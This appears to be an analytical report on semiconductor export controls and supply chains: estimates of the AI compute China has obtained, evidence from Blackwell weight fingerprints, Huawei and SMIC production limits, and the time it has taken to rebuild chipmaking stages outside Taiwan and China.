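Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, citing government officials, wrote in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated nearly three million. Huawei's later accelerator, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies and has a peak speed of about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Two million dies would be enough for a million 910Cs, with the combined peak speed of about 790,000 H100s.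 The actual number of 910Cs is lower because some fail during packaging, and each one also needs HBM.

No known smuggling case comes close to this scale. The failure also happened at a stage with very few suppliers, which shows that having few suppliers helps a government only if they check their customers. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a presumption that advanced logic chips are restricted accelerators. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presents the rule as a response to public requests for clearer procedures. Foundries can overcome the presumption in several ways, such as by having an approved packaging company confirm that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM.

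### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought 140,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI found that trade statistics were consistent with over $3 billion of chips entering China through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. Unusual trade flows can have legal explanations, so trade statistics are weaker evidence than a count of seized chips.

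Prosecutions give firmer evidence but cover only cases that investigators found. In December 2025, for example, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. That is about a twentieth of Epoch AI's figure for Malaysia, though the two periods only partly overlap.

Other cases remain allegations. The Associated Press's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes suspicions that the Singapore-based company Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, which was generally legal before the November rule.

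The table converts the main reported quantities into H100 equivalents, based on peak speed. It leaves out chips made in China, older legal purchases and the RTX Pro orders.

| Source of compute | Reported quantity | Equivalent H100s | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC-made dies that reached Huawei | Over 2 million dies | Up to about 790,000 | Packaging losses and the supply of HBM |
| Smuggling in 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 140,000 | Wide range, and the mix of chips is unknown |
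| Licensed Hopper sales, quarter to October 2026 | $2.4 billion | About 80,000 | Assumes $30,000 per chip |
| Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance's use | 36,000 chips | About 90,000 | Press report of a project still being installed |

Together, these routes have given China the compute of about 1.1 million H100s over several years. Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in one quarter would pay for about 1.5 million Blackwell GPUs at $70,000 each, which have the compute of almost 4 million H100s. Nvidia therefore seems to supply the rest of the world with several times as much compute in a quarter as China has obtained through all these routes.

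An older count also suggests a large American lead. Researchers including Heim compiled a list of about 500 AI clusters and found that by March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the clusters' combined computing performance and China about 15%. But the list covered only 10 to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners had good reason to hide clusters of restricted chips.

### Blackwell fingerprints in Chinese models

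Researchers have a new way to look for traces of the training hardware in a model's weights. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* in November 2026. A model's weights begin as random numbers, which software generates from a value called a seed. The arrangement of these numbers depends on how many processing units the GPU has. The H100 and H200 have 132 units, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Some of the initial values survive training almost unchanged, so a researcher with a model's published weights can search for the seed and chip that would reproduce them.

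The search found Blackwell patterns in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026. Earlier models from the same four companies matched Hopper chips. The method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. DePue expected the best accidental match across 6 trillion combinations to reach about 8 standard deviations. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

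DePue also tested the result on real chips. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights, 445 of them exactly. An H100 could not reproduce them. DePue says unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked his findings. By mid-November, no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical GPUs.

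The patterns are strong evidence that these companies had access to Blackwell chips, but a developer could create the initial weights on one chip and train the model on another. The patterns also can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. In July the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of obtaining GB300 servers and using more of them in Thailand, according to Outlook India.

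The estimated clusters are small by American standards. Unemployment Labs puts the largest, for Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 2,000 to 3,000 GPUs running for two to three months. If 2,500 GPUs ran at 35% of peak speed for 75 days, they would perform:

2,500 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 6.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about one thirty-fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. A country can therefore be short of compute overall while one of its companies gets enough restricted chips to train a capable model. Among the models that Unemployment Labs could read, the newest from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper, so access to Blackwell seems to have been uneven.

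The November rule might have affected all these projects if they used rented chips abroad. Its limit equals roughly 300 Blackwell GPUs, and the best estimate for even the smallest cluster, MiniMax's, is 500 to 600. But BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many it approves.

### Why the gap between models is weak evidence

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. This gap is not reliable evidence that the controls have succeeded or failed, because it also reflects algorithms, talent, spending and access to chips in other countries. Chinese developers can reduce the compute they need by studying published research and training on the outputs of American models.

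Model quality has clearly not tracked compute. At fivefold growth a year, frontier training compute grows about 2.6-fold in seven months, yet Kimi K3 seems to have used far less than 1/2.6 of Grok 4's compute. Other advantages must have made up some of the difference. The controls could therefore have a large effect even if the gap in model quality is small, and a large gap could exist without them.

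The number of users a company can serve would be a better measure, because running popular models takes many chips. A shortage might also slow research, since developers need compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. Companies rarely publish data on either.

### China's restrictions on buying and selling

China's leaders want Chinese companies to rely less on American chips. In 2025 regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, even though the United States had agreed to license exports of the chip. In 2026, according to a report cited by CNA, officials offered companies limited numbers of H200s for training models but wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors for running models.

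China has also restricted exports of minerals. It began requiring licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. On 3 December 2024, a day after the US announced its HBM controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for seven rare earths. That October it announced rules that would cover some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, much as the foreign direct product rule covers goods made with American technology. A month later it suspended those rules and the ban on the three metals for about a year as part of a trade truce.

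China produces about 98% of the world's raw gallium, but AI processors are made of silicon. Gallium matters more for radio chips, lasers and some power electronics, including parts that data centres use. Rare earths go into the magnets of precision motors, including those in chipmaking tools. A long embargo on these materials could therefore delay new equipment and data centres, but fabs would probably keep running on the machines they have. Refiners outside China could recover gallium while making alumina for aluminium, but they would need time to build the equipment.

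These measures have given China bargaining power. They also make US controls less dependable, because Washington may relax its chip rules in exchange for minerals or a trade agreement.

### A compute lead or a faster Chinese rival

Supporters say controls preserve an American lead in the resource that limits AI development. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, makes this case in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Chinese executives provide better evidence because they have little reason to praise the controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November rule "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reports. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to win subsidies or looser rules,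 but high prices and the use of data centres abroad support their claims.

Opponents argue that the controls help Nvidia's rivals. Chinese companies that once preferred Nvidia now have to buy from Huawei and others, giving those suppliers revenue and their engineers experience with demanding customers. Nvidia also loses money it could spend on research. In early 2025 it took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and orders it could no longer use. Kessler made a related argument for H200 exports in January 2026, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to Financial Express.

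Export controls cost Nvidia little in sales in 2026. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company expects revenue of $130 billion in its next quarter without any data-centre computing revenue from China. As long as TSMC can't meet demand, Nvidia can usually sell the chips it doesn't sell in China to someone else. The loss would be more serious if the shortage ended and Nvidia needed new customers.

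The argument that export controls push China to replace foreign chips with its own is partly right. The controls have probably made Chinese AI companies more willing to accept weaker domestic chips, because they can't count on foreign supply. But China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, and its limits on H200 imports suggest that it would have protected domestic suppliers even if American companies could sell freely. The controls also deny Chinese chipmakers EUV machines and HBM, which makes domestic chips harder to improve. Selling finished chips while withholding the tools would reduce Chinese developers' need for domestic chips, but it would also give them more compute immediately.

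## Attempts to rebuild the chain elsewhere

China is trying to rebuild nearly every stage of the chip chain at home because it can't count on foreign suppliers. The United States, Japan and Europe are paying companies to build fabs outside Taiwan, where a blockade or an earthquake could cut off supply. Both efforts test the prediction that a lost link takes years to replace. So far, even experienced companies have needed about three years to open an ordinary fab in a new country, and newcomers at the hardest stages have needed much longer.

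### How far to trust the evidence

Plant schedules are the least reliable evidence of progress. Samsung announced in 2021 that its fab in Taylor, Texas, would start production in 2024, then moved the date to 2026. Intel announced in 2022 that its Ohio site would start production in 2025, and now expects it to start in 2030 or 2031. Companies often publish such dates while they are asking for subsidies.

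Company accounts are harder to embellish, but they can omit important figures. SMIC, China's largest foundry, no longer reports its revenue for each process node, as TSMC does, so its accounts don't show how much it earns from advanced chips.

In a teardown, a laboratory buys a product, opens the chip and measures its transistors and wires under an electron microscope. This can prove that a process exists and often identifies the company that made the die. It can't show how many other dies failed, and a few samples provide little information about production volume.

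News reports of secret prototypes usually rely on unnamed sources. Even when the reports are right, a machine that works once in a laboratory may be many years from running all day in a fab.

### What teardowns show about SMIC

SMIC has to make its advanced chips without EUV machines. In 2022 TechInsights opened a bitcoin-mining chip and found that SMIC had made it with a 7 nm-class process. Mining chips are small and repetitive, so they are easier to manufacture. The Kirin 9000S, which TechInsights took from a Huawei phone in September 2023, was stronger evidence of SMIC's ability to make advanced chips, because a phone processor is far more complex and Huawei was selling the phone in large numbers.

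In 2025 some reports suggested that a new Huawei laptop contained a 5 nm processor, but a TechInsights teardown found that the chip was made with SMIC's existing 7 nm process. That December, TechInsights found that Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor was made with a newer SMIC process, N+3. N+3 is denser than SMIC's 7 nm process but substantially less dense than the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung brought into production in 2020. TechInsights expected yield problems because SMIC prints such fine wiring without EUV.

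Accelerators sold under Huawei's name may contain foreign-made chips. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had found dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of the Ascend 910C. Huawei was still using foreign parts it had acquired earlier, so its sales that year overstated what China could make for itself.

### How many accelerators Huawei can make

Forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output differ mainly in their assumptions about memory. The three below date from the second half of 2025.

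| Source | Forecast for 2026 | Main assumption | Equivalent H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who spoke to Bloomberg | About 600,000 Ascend 910Cs, and up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascend models | Huawei carries out its plan, partly with dies in stock | About 470,000 for the 910Cs |
| SemiAnalysis | 250,000–300,000 Ascend 910Cs | The only HBM is about 2 million Chinese-made stacks | About 200,000–240,000 |
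| Chris McGuire, Council on Foreign Relations | About 4% of Nvidia's total computing performance | Huawei's output is at the high end of estimates | Not stated |

The first and third forecasts roughly agree. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia's data-centre revenue would pay for GPUs equivalent to about 15.5 million H100s a year. Huawei's planned 910Cs would be 3% of that.

Capacity figures alone would suggest a much higher output. An Ascend die measures about 665 mm², so about 80 fit on a wafer. The Financial Times reported in early 2025 that close to 40% of them worked, twice the share of a year before. That gives 32 good dies per wafer:

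1.6 million dies ÷ 32 ≈ 50,000 wafers a year, or about 4,200 a month

At the earlier yield of 20%, SMIC would need 8,300 wafers a month. Gregory Allen wrote in 2025 that SMIC aimed to make 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of that year, six to twelve times what Huawei's plan requires. SMIC may have missed that target, and phone processors use some of the capacity. But the comparison also supports SemiAnalysis's view that HBM limits Huawei more than processor dies do.

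Huawei can make up for weaker chips by linking more of them. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs, which together have about 1.7 times the peak 16-bit speed of the 72 Blackwell GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis estimates that CloudMatrix uses almost four times as much power as the rack. China can supply the electricity, but the system also needs more than five times as many accelerators, each of which needs scarce memory.

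### China's attempt to make HBM

CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, has no measurable share of HBM revenue. But a market tracker could miss memory that a company makes for its own products, and would probably miss small trial shipments.

The 2 million stacks in SemiAnalysis's figure would supply 250,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. CXMT could lose many of its dies during stacking. If each layer in an eight-layer stack had a 95% chance of surviving the process, only 66% of the stacks would work, so a company that is good at making DRAM can still struggle with HBM.

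In September 2025 Huawei announced HBM of its own design for the Ascend 950 series. It said it planned for the first version to hold 128 GB and supply 1.6 terabytes a second, a fifth of the bandwidth of Nvidia's B200. A teardown of a purchased accelerator would show whether Huawei had replaced foreign memory, and several teardowns over time would show whether it was still using foreign memory it had stockpiled.

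### A prototype EUV machine

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It filled most of a factory floor. Former ASML engineers had helped build it, partly with components from older machines. According to the report, the prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip, and the team was struggling to match the optics that Zeiss makes. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

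ASML took about 13 years to go from its first prototypes in 2006 to volume production at its customers. At that pace, the Chinese machine would reach volume production around 2038. The team could be faster, because it knows which approach worked and employs people who have done it before. But even if the machine makes working chips in 2030, the team would still have to raise output, cut downtime and build enough machines for a fab.

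A Chinese immersion machine would matter sooner. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing one from Yuliangsheng. SMIC already knows how to make 7 nm chips on this type of machine, so a reliable domestic version would reduce the harm from a ban on ASML's sales or service, though it would do little to improve the density of SMIC's chips.

### Chinese wafers and polysilicon

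China has made more progress with 300 mm wafers. Eswin Material of Xi'an started production at its first fab in 2020, and stated in its prospectus that it could make 710,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024, about 7% of world capacity. A prospectus is better evidence than an announcement, because investors can sue over false figures. Eswin also reported in it a loss of about 740 million yuan ($100 million) for 2024. Some of its output is test wafers, which fabs use to check machines and which have looser specifications than wafers for finished chips.

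The Semiconductor Industry Association describes a concerted Chinese effort to subsidise wafers of this size. It reports that US wafer imports from China rose from $47 million in 2020 to $193 million in 2022, then fell to $141 million in 2024. The customs code for those years doesn't separate chip wafers from solar ones, so the figures don't prove that American fabs were buying Chinese wafers.

Chip-grade polysilicon has taken longer. The Chinese producer GCL and a state investment fund set up Jiangsu Xinhua in 2015 to make it. Nearly ten years later, the American association still judged that Chinese producers couldn't make it at scale. That may be changing. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, citing Bloomberg, reports that Chinese companies are investing more in this market. Wacker's chief executive, Christian Hartel, expects chips made in China to use mainly Chinese polysilicon. Wacker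 has a reason to stress the threat because it wants more government help, but Hartel is also admitting to investors that his company may lose customers.

China has plenty of silicon to purify. The obstacles to supplying chipmakers are purity and the time customers take to approve a supplier. pv magazine's *Outcome pending on polysilicon action* (2026) puts China's polysilicon output at about 105,000 tonnes in October 2026. Ten days of that output would weigh as much as all the polysilicon that chipmakers were expected to use in 2025.

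### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and promised production in 2024. It later postponed the start to 2025, but began volume production of 4 nm chips in the last quarter of 2024. Reaching volume production took about four and a half years, although TSMC already had the process, the customers and access to every machine. TSMC says the yield is comparable to that of its fabs in Taiwan.

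The original plan was for 20,000 wafers a month, a little over 1% of TSMC's total output. Even so, if the fab made nothing else, it could supply the example cluster of 100,000 accelerators, which needs about 7,000 processor wafers, in about 11 days.

However, TSMC sends Arizona's Blackwell wafers to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans to add packaging in Arizona, and the packaging company Amkor, which announced a plant there in 2023, plans to start production in early 2028. Intel has offered advanced packaging in New Mexico since 2024, but a processor designed for TSMC's CoWoS needs a new package design before Intel can assemble it. Until packaging moves out of Taiwan, a blockade of the island would interrupt the supply of finished accelerators even if Arizona kept producing wafers. The accelerators also need HBM, which comes mostly from South Korea.

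TSMC said in January 2026 that its second Arizona fab would begin volume production of 3 nm chips in the second half of 2027. A third, for 2 nm and A16, is under construction. TSMC expects eventually to have about 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and more advanced chips in Arizona. Toyo Keizai reports that TSMC is building about 20 plants worldwide and considering Texas as another site. TSMC expects its gross margin to slip slightly, to about 66%, in the last quarter of 2026, partly because of the cost of overseas plants.

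### Intel, Samsung and American subsidies

Intel started volume production with its 18A process in Arizona in late 2025. It is the only American company making logic chips this advanced, but most of its output so far has been its own processors. To replace TSMC, it would have to make other companies' large accelerators at a good yield. Samsung has a stronger record as a contract manufacturer and signed a $16.5 billion agreement with Tesla in 2025 for chips from its plant in Taylor, Texas. Customers would have to redesign their processors for either company's process.

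The US government has paid for part of this expansion through the CHIPS Act of 2022. It awarded TSMC $6.6 billion in grants and Samsung about $4.7 billion. In August 2025 it converted most of the support it had not yet paid Intel into shares, which gave it about 10% of the company. A 35% tax credit also applies to much of the cost of a new fab if construction begins by the end of 2026.

The January 2026 chip tariff was narrow. Snell & Wilmer's *The Continued Utilization of Tariffs to Control the Semiconductor Industry* (2026) reports that it added 25% to certain chip imports from 15 January. Mondaq's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors Critical Minerals Announced* notes that the government's fact sheet named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, the class of chip that Washington was preparing to license for China. Imports for American data centres were exempt, so the tariff worked more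 as a charge on chips passing through the United States to China than as protection for American fabs. Cassidy Levy Kent, writing on Mondaq (2026), describes a second phase in which the president can adjust the rate after trade negotiations. The threat of future tariffs gives companies a reason to promise American fabs now, but it can't make those fabs open any sooner.

### Japan and Europe

TSMC and its Japanese partners announced a fab in Kumamoto in late 2021 and began volume production in December 2024. No other major project has gone from announcement to production faster, but the fab uses older processes, from 28 nm to 12 nm, that TSMC had run for years. In February 2026 TSMC said it planned to make 3 nm chips at a second Kumamoto fab. The Japanese chipmaker Rapidus plans to start mass production of 2 nm chips in 2027.

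TSMC's joint venture in Dresden began construction in 2024 and plans to start production in 2027. It will make older types of chips, similar to those from the first Kumamoto fab, mostly for cars and industry. Neither fab could replace any of those that make AI processors. Intel cancelled a much more advanced plant in Magdeburg in 2025, although Germany had offered about €10 billion towards it. The European Union wants 20% of the world's chip production by 2030, but its Court of Auditors expects it to reach only 11.7%.

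### The American price floor for polysilicon

On 6 August 2026 President Trump announced import restrictions on polysilicon in *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives into the United States* (White House, 2026). They took effect as planned on 4 December, Lianhe Zaobao reported that day.

| Product | Minimum import price | Extra duty |
|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon | $21 per kg | None |
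| Ingots and wafers | $100 per kg | 15% |
| Solar cells | $0.22 per watt | 15% |
| Solar modules | $0.38 per watt | 15% |

The duty on British products is 10%. White & Case's *President Trump orders tariffs and price floors in polysilicon Section 232 action* (2026) confirms that raw polysilicon is subject only to the price floor, although some headlines reported a 15% tariff on it.

If the declared price of a shipment is below the minimum, the importer pays the difference. Chinese solar-grade polysilicon cost $5.98 per kilogram in late November, according to pv magazine's *China polysilicon spot trading thins amid steep futures discounts* (2026), so an importer declaring that price would owe $15.02 per kilogram. The importer must also document that the first sale to an independent American buyer will be at or above the minimum, or that a contract signed before the proclamation fixed the terms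 of that sale. Without this documentation, the importer pays the full $21 per kilogram.

The proclamation justifies these measures with the chip industry's argument that American producers need solar sales to keep making chip-grade polysilicon. The US share of polysilicon capacity fell from 50% in 2005 to less than 2% in 2024, and world stocks reached 400,000 tonnes. By weight, that was about 12 years of chipmakers' demand, but most of it was probably solar-grade material they couldn't use.

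The price floor is high enough to help in principle. Lianhe Zaobao reports that Wacker estimates its production cost at $10 to $13 per kilogram, so selling at the $21 floor would leave a profit of at least $8 per kilogram. Finding customers is harder. Polysilicon goes to companies that make ingots and wafers, and according to the proclamation, the American solar industry imports virtually all of its ingots and wafers. Wacker says the measures are not enough, and the future of its $2.5 billion plant in Tennessee remains uncertain.

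The government also offers relief to companies that commit to building American polysilicon, ingot, wafer or solar-cell plants. During construction they can import approved quantities without paying the new duties, as long as they start building by 20 January 2029. This should eventually create customers for American polysilicon, but until then the companies may keep buying cheaper foreign material.

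### Whether chip wafers are covered

The polysilicon tariff appears to cover chip wafers. White & Case, Hunton (2026) and Wiley (on Mondaq, 2026) all list customs code 3818.00.0040 among the affected products. The US International Trade Commission created that code in July for round, doped silicon wafers "of a kind used for semiconductor fabrication". Square solar wafers have a separate code (USITC, 2026). White & Case nevertheless describes the downstream targets as solar products only, which doesn't fit the definition. In November, customs officials released test codes for the price floors on polysilicon and solar cells but none for wafers, according to GHY's *Section 232 Tariff on Polysilicon and Its Derivatives* (2026). Those codes were only for software testing, so the lack of one for wafers doesn't prove that wafers are exempt.

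The price floor should rarely affect chip wafers. If a polished 300 mm wafer costs $120 and weighs 128 grams, its price is about $940 per kilogram, more than nine times the minimum. The 15% duty would add $18, or about 0.1% of the value of a finished wafer worth $20,000. The duty would matter more to a fab that makes cheap chips. If the fab bought a blank wafer for $50 and sold the finished one for $1,000, the duty would equal 0.75% of its revenue.

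The Semiconductor Industry Association had asked for "cost-competitive access" to polysilicon and wafers. American wafer plants can't meet demand, so American fabs can't avoid the duty just by buying domestic wafers. The United States imported $1.53 billion of wafers in 2024, so a 15% duty on the same purchases would cost chipmakers at most about $230 million a year, since the import figure includes solar wafers. Fabs in Taiwan and South Korea don't pay the duty. The relief applies only to plants that make the materials, so building a chip fab doesn't qualify.

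The policy also discouraged stockpiling. GHY reports that from September, customs officials could stop a company from importing certain polysilicon products until 4 December if it was buying far more than usual. This kept importers from avoiding the duties, but stocks had protected chipmakers from several earlier shortages. A government mainly concerned with interruptions would have encouraged fabs and wafer makers to build up chip-grade stocks first.

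### Replacement times by stage

The table counts from the first serious commitment to volume delivery. Some starting dates are approximate, because companies rarely announce when they begin research.

| Stage | Example | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older logic chips | TSMC in Kumamoto | About 3 years | Achieved |
| 4 nm logic | TSMC in Arizona | About 4.5 years | Achieved |
| 2 nm logic by a newcomer | Rapidus, with IBM's help | More than 4 years | Planned for 2027 |
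| 7 nm logic without EUV | SMIC, from about 2017 to the 2023 phone chip | About 6 years | Achieved, with low reported yields |
| Advanced packaging | Amkor in Arizona | More than 4 years | Planned for 2028 |
| HBM | CXMT, from about 2023 | More than 3 years | No measurable market share by mid-2026 |
| 300 mm wafers | Eswin Material, from about 2018 | 6 to 7 years | Achieved, at a loss |
| Chip-grade polysilicon | Jiangsu Xinhua, from 2015 | More than 9 years | Not at scale by August 2025 |
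| EUV machines | Chinese programme, from about 2019 | 9 to 11 years | Target for first working chips, not volume |

These cases support the prediction, but the Chinese ones probably understate how long rebuilding would take under a complete embargo. SMIC, CXMT and Eswin all bought foreign machines, and SMIC hired engineers with experience at TSMC. A country that also had to build its own tools would need to solve several of these problems at once. On the other hand, some of the companies had other priorities and could still buy foreign products. A government that treated the loss as an emergency might spend more and accept poor yields, as China seems to be doing with accelerators.

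Market size also doesn't predict how hard a stage is to copy. Wafer makers earn far less than foundries, yet Eswin took longer to reach a modest share of the wafer market than TSMC took to move a leading process to another continent. Moving a process within one company is much easier than learning it from scratch.

### Resilience against control

More production sites reduce the harm from an accident but can make supply harder to restrict. Suppose four countries each make a quarter of the world's advanced processors. Losing one would remove 25% of supply, but a government that wanted to cut off a buyer would need all four to cooperate. If each had a 90% chance of agreeing and decided independently, the chance that all four would agree is about 66%.

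The effect of a new site depends on who owns it. TSMC's Arizona fabs protect customers against some events in Taiwan, but they don't add another foundry company. The US government also has direct authority over the buildings, so Taiwan loses some influence. That may be one reason Taiwanese officials want TSMC's overseas fabs to stay two generations behind those at home. If Rapidus succeeded, chip designers would have another company to turn to, and Japan's government would gain a say over Rapidus's customers.

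New foundries in allied countries do less to weaken controls on equipment, because Rapidus, Samsung and Intel all depend on ASML's EUV machines and service. Those controls would weaken much more if China produced EUV machines in volume, since its fabs could then expand without permission from any foreign government.

At the start of the chain, governments can pay for larger stocks and second suppliers of polysilicon, crucible quartz and helium without giving up much control over AI, because these materials are poor tools for controlling it. At the foundry, HBM and lithography stages, governments have to decide how much control to give up for a safer supply.
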